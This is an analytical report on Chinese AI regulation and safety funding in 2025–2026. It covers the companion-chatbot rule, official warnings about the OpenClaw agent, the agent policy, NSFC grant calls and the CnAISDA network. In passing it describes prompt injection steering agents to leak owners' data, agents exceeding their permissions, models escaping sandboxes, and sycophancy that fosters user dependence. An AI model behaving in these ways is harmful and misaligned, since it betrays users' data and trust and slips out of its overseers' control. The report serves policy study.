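Much of the list of banned content repeats the 2023 generative AI rules, but Article 8 also forbids providers from pleasing users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. AI researchers call this sycophancy and study it as a flaw in how developers train models. This ban is the part of the rule closest to technical safety research, because to detect sycophancy a provider would have to measure how its model behaves over many conversations, which a keyword list can't do.

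### What changed between draft and final text

The comparison below uses the Chinese text of the draft and a Japanese translation of the final rule by the law firm City-Yuwa.

| Point | Draft, December 2025 | Final rule, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any service that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users | Only continuous emotional interaction; customer service, question answering, work, study and research tools are exempt |
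| Suicide and self-harm | A person takes over the conversation | Provider intervenes, for example by offering help |
| Minors | Guardian must consent to emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian must consent to other companion services for under-14s |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance, risk warnings and prompt help |
| Training on users' conversations | Needs the user's separate consent | Needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
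| Serious safety risks | Restrict or stop the service, keep records and report to the authorities | Restrict or stop the service and keep records |
| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases; 100,000 to 200,000 if the violation endangers life or health and does harm |

Human takeover would have been among the most expensive duties, since a large company would have needed trained staff on call day and night. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* had predicted that companies would find the draft extremely difficult to implement. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the CAC removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The CAC also changed the title of the "service regulation" chapter to mention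 promotion first, and added childcare to the uses it encourages.

The narrower consent rule may benefit companies more than any of this. People tell companion chatbots a lot about themselves, and developers can now train on the less sensitive parts without asking each user separately.

The CAC tightened the rule for minors overall but loosened its parental consent requirement. The draft required a guardian's consent for all minors who used emotional companions, while the final rule requires it only for those under 14. AI Safety in China still counts this requirement among the tougher provisions. A 16-year-old can now use a chatbot without asking a parent, as long as it isn't a virtual partner or relative. The provider must still switch the account to a mode for minors, which has to offer time limits and let parents block particular characters.

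The new fines equal the maximum that departmental rules can set. Adding them is the opposite of what the CAC did in 2023, when it removed the fine from its draft rules on generative AI.

Article 3 of the draft said that supervision should prevent "misuse and loss of control" (*lanyong shikong*, 滥用失控). The final text drops the phrase and says the services should aim for improvement and good. In a rule about companion chatbots, *shikong* (loss of control) probably meant that the services, or people's use of them, would get out of hand. It is very unlikely to have meant an AI escaping its operators. Counting how often officials use the word would therefore exaggerate their interest in runaway AI.

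### Reports of harm

There is no sign that a leader's statement about companion chatbots prompted the draft. The State Council had encouraged such products. Its 2017 AI plan called for assistants capable of emotional interaction, as 董 and 汪 (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, point out. Its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 called for faster development of companion-type applications, four months before the CAC proposed to restrict them.

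Xi's April 2025 request for ethical criteria and application specifications could be read to include companion chatbots, but it could equally include almost any other AI product. It gave the CAC political justification for regulating companion chatbots but no reason to choose them over other products.

Reports of harm are a better explanation. In April 2023 MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores because of pornographic content, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Its product manager said that 80 per cent of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the characters they created. In June 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned the company behind another app, Zhumengdao, over vulgar content that harmed minors. In a January 2026 review of the draft, lawyers at Han Kun Law Offices cited media reports that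 "extreme" incidents had made the government see regulation as more urgent.

The two named cases concerned sexual content, which the authorities could already act against, but most of the rule's new provisions concern dependence and suicide. Foreign events may have contributed to these provisions, since by 2025 researchers and courts in other countries were also examining the psychological effects of chatbots. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes emotional dependence as a risk that had become increasingly prominent in China as these services grew, so the regulator did not need a leader's speech to notice it.

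The CAC could also act quickly because it could base the rule on existing laws. The final rule cites the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and the State Council's regulation on protecting minors online. The rule was published eleven weeks after the comment period ended.

### Companies withdraw their companions

The largest technology companies removed companion features from their general chatbots instead of adapting them. Tencent removed its companion service from Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued theirs on Doubao and Qianwen on 15 July, the day the rule took effect. Alibaba closed its service immediately, while ByteDance gave users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, before permanent deletion on 15 October.

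Sixth Tone notes that companies had already been tightening control of these services because of suggestive content, so the rule wasn't the only pressure. The timing still strongly suggests that it was the immediate cause. To keep offering virtual partners to adults, the owner of a general chatbot would have had to identify the minors among its users, whereas a specialised app can check everyone. After 15 July the operators of several smaller chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qianwen and began to require proof of identity.

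*AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that ByteDance's platform hosted more than 8 million user-made chatbots by May 2024 and that the Shanghai cyberspace office has shut down 14,000 such chatbots. ASPI argues that the rule shifts control over how a chatbot speaks from users to platforms. It also warns that officials could stretch the ban on leading minors into "unsafe behaviours" to cover support for independent journalism or civil society. The wording would allow that reading, though ASPI doesn't cite a case.

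Rules on related subjects are following. Han Kun Law Offices reports that, in the same weeks as the final companion rule, the CAC published draft rules on digital virtual humans and MIIT issued a set of standards for humanoid robots. TC260 has made the security of human-like chatbots one of its six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026.

### OpenClaw and the official warnings

Agents became a public issue in China with OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install themselves and connect to a language model. It can then use other software on the owner's behalf. A misread instruction may lead an agent to delete files or send them to someone, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

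The newsletter AI Safety in China traces the official response. On 5 February 2026 MIIT warned through its vulnerability database that some versions of OpenClaw carried relatively high security risks. In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, described dangers including malicious plugins and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page. When an agent reads the page as part of its task, it treats them as a command and may, for example, pass on its owner's data.

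A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the Chinese slang for running OpenClaw. The ministry also worried that the agent could spread misinformation. The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning over 100,000 times.

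CNCERT then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 released a draft practice guide on how to install, configure, use and remove OpenClaw. The AI Industry Alliance collected good practices from cloud companies and began testing their platforms. Cloud providers are the obvious place to apply pressure because nobody runs OpenClaw as a single service that the CAC could refuse to register.

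Officials and companies had started working on agent safety before OpenClaw spread. Thirteen Chinese companies signed the Alliance's commitments on agent safety in early February, and standards bodies were already drafting a national standard on agent security frameworks and an industry standard for the protocol that connects agents to outside tools. AI Safety in China expects the episode to speed up that work considerably. That seems right, because the episode gave officials a specific product with known flaws and an anxious public to respond to.

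TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents that describes eleven security threats. The report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next, but it also recommends limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to intervene. The committee proposed eight new standards and wants to write six of them within one to two years.

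### The May 2026 agent policy

On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued their Implementation Opinions on agents. Official accounts present the policy mainly as a way to promote growth. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the three agencies want to carry out the State Council's AI Plus programme and foster orderly growth. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) also links the document to the drive for widespread use of AI by 2027. The policy promotes agents in 19 settings, including energy, health care, the courts and banking, according to a University of Hong Kong summary.

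The safety part lists data poisoning, manipulation of algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control" as risks, The Straits Times reports. It calls for developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and for users to keep the final say over what an agent decides on its own.

In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official uses a slightly different term, *xingwei shikong* (行为失控), or loss of control over behaviour. The official lists it alongside privacy leaks and actions that exceed an agent's permissions, and attributes all three to agents' high autonomy and extensive access. Here *shikong* has a more technical meaning than in the companion draft. It describes a deployed product doing things its user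 didn't authorise, a fault engineers can reproduce and fix. The term could also cover a system that deliberately resists correction, but neither account mentions one.

The document is an opinion, so it can't impose penalties. The Straits Times writes that the document "requires" developers to improve their controls, and companies will probably take it seriously because the CAC decides whether they may launch a service. The CAC official says the policy sets red lines, but most of its reported content urges flexible action towards a goal, which Ang calls charcoal.

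| Document on agents | Issued by | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and guidance on OpenClaw, February and March 2026 | MIIT's vulnerability database, CNCERT, Ministry of State Security | Advice |
| Practice guide on OpenClaw, in draft | TC260 | Voluntary |
| Implementation Opinions, 8 May 2026 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT | Policy to carry out, without penalties |
| Mandatory standard on agent safety, in drafting | None yet | None until the authorities issue it |

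An agent that generates content for the public already needs a CAC filing under the 2023 rules, and its operator has duties under the Cybersecurity Law. The mandatory standard would be the first to set technical requirements specifically for agents. China's labelling standard took just under a year to go from public draft to taking effect. At that pace, an agent standard published in draft at the start of 2027 would apply from around the end of that year, though labelling was a simpler problem. If the drafters follow TC260's report, they will mostly write tests for data leaks and misuse of tools.

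### Fines for companions, guidance for agents

The CAC official says the agent policy is a concrete measure to carry out the AI Plus opinions. In the same answer, the official quotes Xi's April 2025 requests at length, which meets one of the tests for influence. But the policy came more than a year after the study session and three months after the first OpenClaw warning. Xi's words gave the agencies a general mandate, and AI Plus gave them an adoption target. OpenClaw is the most likely reason the policy addresses agents that exceed their permissions.

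Agents thus received the weaker policy instrument despite the stronger leadership signal. One reason is that the signal was mixed. A ministry that fined companies for agents' mistakes would be working against the State Council's adoption target. Agents had also become strategically valuable. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) points out that, about two weeks before the policy appeared, the authorities had blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes general-purpose agents.

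The State Council had also wanted more companion chatbots, so its support for an industry can't be the whole explanation. Children make sympathetic victims, and few companies would argue in public for selling them virtual partners. Companion services also have an identifiable operator whom regulators can tell to switch a feature off. Harm from a self-installed agent may come from the user's settings, a stranger's plugin or another company's model, and regulators haven't yet decided how to divide the blame.

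### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in the event's nine years. He said AI should "always remain under human control". Kristy Loke, a research fellow who studies China's AI governance, sums up the speech in four themes: openness, awareness of risk and safety, cultural diversity, and global governance by consensus. She considers openness the central theme. Her account appears in the Asia Society collection *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

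Two other contributors to the collection, who both went to Shanghai, disagree about how much the safety theme matters. Paul Triolo calls Xi's remarks groundbreaking, and a leading safety researcher joked to him that they "could have been written by me". Triolo argues that the Chinese idea of *anquan* is beginning to include loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons.

Alvin Wang Graylin heard a different view from people close to the regulators, who still understood safety as security and control of information and paid comparatively little attention to weapons misuse. He found that Chinese laboratories treat safety mostly as a matter of compliance. He expects proposals about AI escaping human control to make little progress, and thinks cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI is more likely to succeed.

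Triolo and Graylin disagree partly because Triolo is writing about what Xi said and what safety specialists are building, while Graylin is writing about what regulators enforce. The companion rule and the filing system support Graylin, but he may have been too pessimistic about official interest in loss of control. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework, which lists sandbox escapes and deception, came out two months later, although it is voluntary.

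The speech cannot have caused the agent policy, which the three agencies had published ten weeks earlier. In it, they wrote that users should have the final decision over their agents, a practical version of what Xi asked for in July. TC260 had recommended something similar for critical decisions in 2025. Xi was therefore endorsing an idea that was already circulating below him and that he had himself put forward in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Looking only for rules that followed the speech would miss the most relevant policy.

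The documents released at the conference aren't good evidence that the speech influenced policy documents, though it could still have affected later ones. ASPI records that the NDRC, MIIT and the CAC each published an international plan during the event. The CAC's plan, an initiative on trustworthy agents, called for a security framework covering their whole life cycle. An agency can't write and clear such a text in a day or two, so the speech and the initiative were presumably both prepared for the conference. The initiative is addressed to other countries and places no new requirements on Chinese companies.

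Xi endorsed "open source and openness" on 17 July, and two days later Alibaba said that its next model, Qwen-3.8, would be open, after keeping the previous one closed. The timing suggests a direct response but doesn't establish one. ASPI traces the slogan to the 2017 AI plan and reads it as a broad call to share technology, not a promise that every model will be open. Graylin's contacts described Alibaba's earlier choice to keep some models closed as a business decision, and this one may have been too.

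Xi's most specific promise in the accounts of the speech was to offer 5,000 places on AI training courses to people from developing countries over five years. Neither Graylin and colleagues nor ASPI mentions any new money for safety research.

### The September warnings

On 1 September, the CAC's Wang Lihong warned about models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. OpenAI's role in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which came to light only after Xi had spoken, is a more direct source for this warning than his speech, which discussed human control in general terms. The break-in was a recent example of the specific kind of failure Wang described.

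Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on 13 September in a magazine run by the CAC. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he warned of hostile forces spreading political rumours with generative AI, foreign spies collecting data with it, and Chinese users leaking secrets by entering them into foreign products. He also warned that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems. According to The Straits Times, he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as threats to China's critical infrastructure.

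Both officials discussed *anquan* and mentioned the power of frontier models. Wang was concerned that a developer might lose control of its own system. The reported parts of Chen's article describe China's enemies using systems that obey them. That threat is a reason to build stronger network defences and domestic chips, but it gives little reason to support research on whether a model will obey its developer.

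Chen's recommendations are similar. He asked for stronger security reviews, better coordination among departments, and an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and issue early warnings. Xi had requested a monitoring and early warning system in April 2025, and more than sixteen months later a minister was still recommending building part of it. Chen also wanted more research, but into AI's basic principles, chips, software and development trends, and Xi had listed comparable subjects.

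The two articles and Framework 3.0 appeared within two weeks of each other, shortly before Xi and Donald Trump met in late September to discuss AI and other subjects. Officials may have wanted to show that China took the risks seriously, or to set out its complaints about American models, before the talks began. The concerns may still be sincere, but the talks could explain the timing independently of the July speech.

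Chen also called for faster work on laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight. A law that covered research and development would go further than both the companion rule and the 2023 Measures, and could apply to an agent that escapes during testing. But the Ministry of State Security is not among the bodies that have promised to write one.

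## Safety in the state's research grants

Chinese regulators have responded to the leadership's calls for safe AI with rules, frameworks and warnings, but research funders have changed much less. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) issued at least four calls for AI research between March 2023 and January 2026, worth 143 million to 173 million yuan in total (about $20 million to $24 million). On a generous count, just under a tenth of that money was for safety topics. None of the topics mentioned deception, help with weapons or an AI system escaping its operators' control. A separate national programme published a call in June 2026 in which one of the six tasks was on safety, but the call didn't include the amount of funding.

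The NSFC also funds AI research through ordinary grants, but researchers choose their own topics for those, so its calls for proposals are better evidence of what officials want.

### Five calls and their safety topics

| Call | Planned projects | Money on offer (yuan) | Length | Topics on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC, explainable AI, 2023 | 25–30 at about 0.8 million; 6–8 at about 3 million | 38–48 million | 3 or 4 years | Part of 1 in 18 |
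| NSFC, special programme, 2024 | 10–15 at an average of 2–3 million | 35 million | 2 years | 3 in 12 |
| NSFC, explainable AI, 2025 | About 15 at 0.4 million; 6 at 3 million; 3 at 8–12 million | 48–60 million | 3 or 4 years | None in 17 |
| NSFC, explainable AI, 2026 | About 5 at 2 million; 4 at 3–5 million | 22–30 million | 3 years | Part of 1 in 11 |
| National major programme, 2026 | Up to 43 | Not published | 2 years | 1 in 6 |

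Three of these calls belong to the NSFC's major research programme on explainable and generalizable AI. People can follow how an explainable model reaches its answers, and a generalizable one can handle tasks beyond its training. The NSFC justified the programme in almost the same words in all three years. It said that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, is hard to explain, needs a lot of data and isn't robust, meaning that it can fail when its inputs are unusual or someone tampers with them.

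The first of the three, NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023), mentions attacks on AI models under the heading of privacy. Most of that topic is about training models on encrypted data, but the NSFC also wanted ways to analyse, carry out, defend against and repair attacks that use "adversarial examples, backdoors, etc." An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model go wrong, and a backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The topic also includes methods for interfering with, sabotaging and controlling models, but the NSFC does not explain these further.

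The 2024 special programme made safety one of its three main directions, according to NYU Shanghai's summary of the call for its staff, *2024 NSFC Special Program “Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence”* (2024). One of the three safety topics is how to evaluate whether people can trust their interactions with AI. Another, on the theory of building security and controllability into models, is the closest any of the five calls comes to research on keeping AI under human control. The third combines recognising AI-generated content, which helps the authorities trace it, with aligning models with ethical values, which changes how the models behave. Safety researchers would normally treat these as separate subjects. The summary uses both "governance and safety" and "Governance and Security" for the field, presumably because the Chinese original uses *anquan*, which can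 mean either safety or security.

In January 2025, the NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) dropped the material on attacks and added nothing on safety in its place. The topics closest to safety were automated mathematical proof, which the NSFC hoped would make AI systems more reliable, and checks on whether simulated environments are realistic. Much of the rest covered biology and materials science, with projects on virtual cells, rare diseases and metals.

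The following year's guide, NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), includes "safe decision-making" (安全决策) in a topic on world models. A world model predicts how its surroundings will change, so that a robot, for example, can plan its movements. Safety here means avoiding physical accidents, such as dropping things or driving into people. In one of the topic's four parts, researchers would study how a robot can estimate uncertainty and plan within limits on risk. Another part sets a target of no more than 5 per cent for how often the model breaks physical rules, such as the conservation of energy.

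The national major programme's safety task is about scientific accuracy. The programme office (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室) describes it in its first public call of the year, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026). The task is to build a toolkit that finds and repairs hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, when scientists use AI in their research. The toolkit must catch at least 90 per cent of invented citations, reduce the average hallucination rate by at least 15 per cent, and detect at least ten new types of security risk. One risk the office mentions is attackers tampering with the outside tools an AI system uses. Three teams will compete on the same task, a method the office calls "horse racing" (赛马制).

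The word "alignment" in the title of this task refers to making a model's output agree with the laws of nature. The NSFC's 2026 guide uses the same Chinese word, *duiqi* (对齐), for matching microscope images to written diagnoses. A keyword search for alignment research would therefore find projects unrelated to whether a model follows its developer's intentions.

The biggest item in the national programme is up to 18 projects to build scientific agents that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. The fields include chemistry, drug discovery and crop and livestock breeding. The agents should complete at least 95 per cent of their main tasks and reach at least 30,000 users. The office wants them to run safely and within set constraints, but doesn't ask for tests of whether they would help a user make a toxin. In its 2026 call, the NSFC likewise includes an AI platform for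 designing biological parts that survive extreme conditions, but doesn't ask for a check on misuse.

### Calculating the safety share

The amount of safety funding in the 2023 guide depends on what counts as safety. The NSFC planned 25 to 30 small exploratory grants of about 0.8 million yuan each (20 million to 24 million in total) and six to eight larger grants of about 3 million each (18 million to 24 million in total). The combined total is 38 million to 48 million yuan.

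The NSFC doesn't divide the money by topic. If every topic within a tier received an equal share, the ten exploratory topics would get 2 million to 2.4 million yuan each, and the eight larger ones 2.25 million to 3 million each.

| What counts as safety | Topics | Money (million yuan) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks only, such as deception, weapons misuse and loss of control | None | 0 | 0% |
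| Attacks on models as well | 1 exploratory | 2–2.4 | 5% |
| Any topic that mentions robust or explainable methods as well | 5 exploratory, 3 larger | 16.75–21 | 44% |
| Everything that serves the programme's stated aim | All 18 | 38–48 | 100% |

There is a reasonable case for counting work on explainability and robustness as safety research. Someone who can see how a model reached an answer may notice that it is deceiving them, and a robust model is harder to trick into dangerous behaviour. Safety researchers outside China work on both problems.

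Whether a topic counts as safety research also depends on its purpose. The explainability topics in the 2023 guide include analysing light spectra and designing proteins. In the protein topic, the NSFC wants at least three new types of medical protein, and explainability is a feature of the tool that designs them. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counts robustness and interpretability work as frontier safety only when it concerns frontier models, mainly large models and AI for scientific research. Most of the 44 per cent does not concern such models or has a purpose other than safety.

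The best estimate for 2023 is therefore about 5 per cent. It rises to 10 per cent if the count includes a topic on the robustness of transformers (the design behind most chatbots) and several other kinds of network. Even 5 per cent is a high estimate, because it includes the whole of a topic that is mostly about privacy.

By the same method, the three safety topics in the 2024 special programme account for 8.75 million yuan, or a quarter of its funding. Counting only the topic on controllability lowers the share to 8 per cent, while adding a topic on highly reliable datasets to the three raises it to a third. In 2026 the whole world-model topic would account for 3 million to 5 million yuan, or 14 to 17 per cent. Its part on safe decisions would account for about a quarter of that if all four parts received equal funding.

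Adding the generous figures for the four NSFC calls gives 14 million to 16 million yuan, about $2 million. More than half comes from the 2024 special programme. Without it, the share falls to about 5 per cent.

These are small amounts for the NSFC. The Natural Science Fund's 2026 budget is 41.86 billion yuan, according to CGTN (2026), the state's international broadcaster. The whole explainable AI call for that year is worth less than 0.1% of that budget, even before spreading the grants over three years.

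The call also offered less money than any of the four other programmes in the same round for which NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) gives budgets. The largest of the four, on intelligent software, had a planned budget of about 49 million yuan. One of its topics is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Some of that work could help make AI safer, so a search limited to AI programmes will miss some relevant funding.

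### Before and after the leadership's statements

| Date | Statement or call | Safety in the call |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | NSFC guide for 2023 | Part of one topic |
| 28 April 2023 | Politburo mentions general AI and preventing risks | – |
| October 2023 | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative | – |
| July 2024 | Plenum calls for an AI safety supervision system | – |
| November 2024 | NSFC special programme | Three topics |
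| 24 January 2025 | NSFC guide for 2025 | None |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | – |
| January 2026 | NSFC guide for 2026 | Part of one topic |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | – |
| June 2026 | National major programme | One task |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi speaks at the World AI Conference | – |

Safety topics appeared, disappeared and came back in a different form. Only the 2024 special programme might show a leadership statement leading to research funding. NYU Shanghai announced it on 19 November, four months after the plenum, and applications closed about three weeks later. The programme was outside the NSFC's main annual round, so the timing fits a response to the plenum.

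That is the only evidence for a link. According to NYU Shanghai's summary, the call's stated reasons are a lack of breakthroughs in basic AI research, high costs, scarce data, incomplete evaluation systems and "inadequate governance and safety frameworks". The summary doesn't mention the plenum or Xi. TC260 had also published its first safety framework in September, and ChatGPT had been out for two years, so NSFC officials had other reasons to think about safety that autumn. If the plenum had permanently changed the foundation's priorities, the guide that followed in January should also have shown some sign of it.

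The 2025 study session is a fairer test, because the NSFC had nine months to respond before its next guide. Xi had asked for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the 2026 guide has no topic on any of them. Its line on safe decisions can be explained without politics, because any robot has to avoid collisions. The total funding on offer also fell by about half from the year before.

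The NSFC also dropped the small exploratory grants. It planned 25 to 30 of them in 2023 and about 15 in 2025, at half the value. In 2026 it offered only larger projects, which require a record of earlier results. That makes the programme harder to enter for researchers in a young field such as AI safety.

In April 2025 Xi asked for research on basic theory, domestic chips and software, and the 2026 funding calls cover both theory and software extensively. The NSFC asks for explanations of why larger models perform better, and one task in the national programme requires scientific software to run on at least three Chinese computing architectures. The funders' priorities therefore match what Xi said about research. But the 2025 guide had already covered basic theory three months before he spoke, so he was at least partly endorsing existing policy.

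The overall goal of the national programme, for China to lead the world in AI and become a main centre of innovation, also closely follows the State Council's 2017 plan. The goal includes "relatively complete" AI laws and ethical norms, though none of the six tasks in the 2026 call is about writing them. Xi's Shanghai speech came too late to affect the call. Applications closed on 16 July, the day before he spoke, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026).

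Another explanation for the lack of safety topics is that the funders are focused on using AI for science. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarises an analysis of the NSFC's 2026 call by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China. She describes a systematic effort to bring AI into scientific discovery, with modest individual grants. All six tasks in the national programme serve the same aim. A safety project has the best chance in these calls if it makes AI more useful to scientists, for example by catching false citations.

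### What the calls leave unpublished

The calls set out what funders planned to pay for, but there appears to be no public list of awards that matches the winners to these topics. The NSFC could, for example, have received no good proposal on controllability in 2024 and given the money to another topic. The 35 million yuan is the planned budget for the whole programme, and the summary does not reserve any of it for safety.

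Safety research can also go uncounted when it is funded under another label. The 2025 guide has a broad topic on the fundamentals of large models, including chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers. A researcher could win a grant under this topic to study whether those steps reveal a model's real reasoning, which is a safety question, although the NSFC lists the subject as basic theory. Chinese researchers usually give grant numbers in their papers, so someone could trace part of this money from publications. Many papers from the 2024 programme, whose projects run until the end of 2026, have yet to appear.

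The national programme publishes less about its funding than the NSFC does. Applicants have to find at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan the central government provides, so it pays at most a fifth of a project's cost. The rest might come from companies, local governments or the institutions themselves. These terms favour research that has a customer. A company might well pay for a tool that reduces hallucinations, but it has less reason to sponsor a study of models that deceive their developers.

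The programme office also refers to lead organisations whose platforms will use the finished tools. It must have chosen them outside this call, which doesn't list what it pays them. The call's title describes its projects as "public projects" (公开项目), which suggests that others are not public. The call also doesn't cover core funding for state laboratories.

The calls also don't show how many people apply. If few researchers propose safety projects, the problem is a shortage of specialists. If many apply and fail, the obstacle is the NSFC's reviewers or priorities, and a statement from top leaders could make more of a difference.

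### A dedicated fund abroad

Britain's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The project had initial backing of more than £15 million (roughly 140 million yuan), according to the UK government's official announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Individual grants could reach £1 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits across the project. The government also invited other funders to join, so the total may have grown since launch.

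The launch figure is about nine times the generous estimate for safety topics in the four NSFC calls. The largest British grant would be worth three to five times the average grant in the 2024 special programme.

A direct comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Canadian public bodies, companies and charities contribute to the British project, whereas the NSFC figures cover only central government money. The NSFC's amounts also cover direct costs, such as equipment and labour, but not the host institution's overheads. Research staff usually cost less in China, so the same sum, converted at the exchange rate, buys more research there.

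The difference in how the programmes are designed may matter as much as the difference in funding. Everyone who applies to the Alignment Project proposes work on alignment, and alignment specialists advise the project. In the NSFC's calls, a safety researcher has to fit a project under a heading such as world models or privacy, then compete with the researchers that heading was written for. Only the 2024 special programme had separate headings for safety.

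### Proposals for a minimum share

Some Chinese experts have proposed reserving a fixed share of research spending for safety. The highest proposed share, at least a third, comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign specialists. Statements from two of these meetings called on governments and companies to spend that much of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. The signatories included former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI.

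Others suggested a smaller share. Concordia AI records that the investor Kai-Fu Lee, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, all supported companies devoting a minimum of between 10 and 20 per cent of funding or staff to safety. Concordia found that the idea had previously been almost absent from Chinese debate, and that support for it came mainly from a small, influential group.

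No Chinese funder or ministry appears to have adopted any of these figures. None of the five calls reserves a share for safety, and Xi didn't ask for one at the April 2025 study session. The closest proposal in a legal text is in the scholars' draft AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which suggests tax credits for companies that work on safety and governance.

Ant Group says it already meets a target of this kind. In December 2023 Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president of the company, said that nearly 20 per cent of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. Concordia notes that outsiders can't verify the claim. Ni didn't say how much of that work concerned severe risks rather than the content controls required to pass the CAC's filing.

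A third of the money in the four NSFC calls would have been 48 million to 58 million yuan, more than three times the generous estimate of what the calls offered for safety. Ten per cent, the lowest proposed share, would have been 14 million to 17 million yuan, about the same as that estimate. The NSFC may therefore have come close to the lowest share without having a target, largely because of one special programme.

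A minimum share would also need a definition of safety, and a loose definition would make the rule easy to satisfy. The NSFC could have counted every topic that mentions robust or explainable methods, reported a safety share of 44 per cent for 2023, and exceeded the one-third target without including any topic on deception, weapons or loss of control.

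## Safety institutes and the change in what researchers study

The state's calls for proposals offered very little money for frontier AI safety, but Chinese researchers published many more papers on it. Concordia AI counted an average of 6 a month in mid-2023 and 57 in April 2026. The growth began before the leadership's most specific statements on AI safety, and most of the research groups behind the papers are at universities. New safety institutes also opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and in February 2025 a group of well-connected experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which has no visible budget of its own.

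### A national institute without its own budget

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, which China attended. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese experts who then wanted China to have its own institute. The Carnegie Endowment published the paper, which draws on dozens of interviews.

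In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute. A month later, the plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety, which some people took as a sign of the leadership's support. Rival groups then competed to become the national institute, and several websites claimed to represent it. The plenum may have strengthened the case for an institute, but the experts had already taken the idea from abroad.

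CnAISDA launched at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists its founding members as including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, two think tanks under MIIT, also joined. The China Center has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or speak for industry among members who worry about safety.

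CnAISDA represents China in talks with foreign institutes and advises the government. It doesn't test models, though several of its members do. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to be only in English. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and has more than 100 full-time staff. In October 2026, ChinaTalk still described CnAISDA as a network of people who already worked for other institutions.

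Former vice foreign minister Fu Ying said that CnAISDA had government support, but it is unclear which ministry gave it. Because CnAISDA is a network, officials don't have to choose among the rival groups, and China can join the international discussion without imposing tests on its own companies. In Paris the association published a six-point initiative that encouraged countries to invest more in safety research, but the initiative didn't specify an amount or commit China to any spending.

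### Did the experts influence Xi?

Singer and colleagues argue that the people behind CnAISDA may have shaped Xi's thinking. If so, the assumption that the leader speaks first and researchers respond is at least partly wrong.

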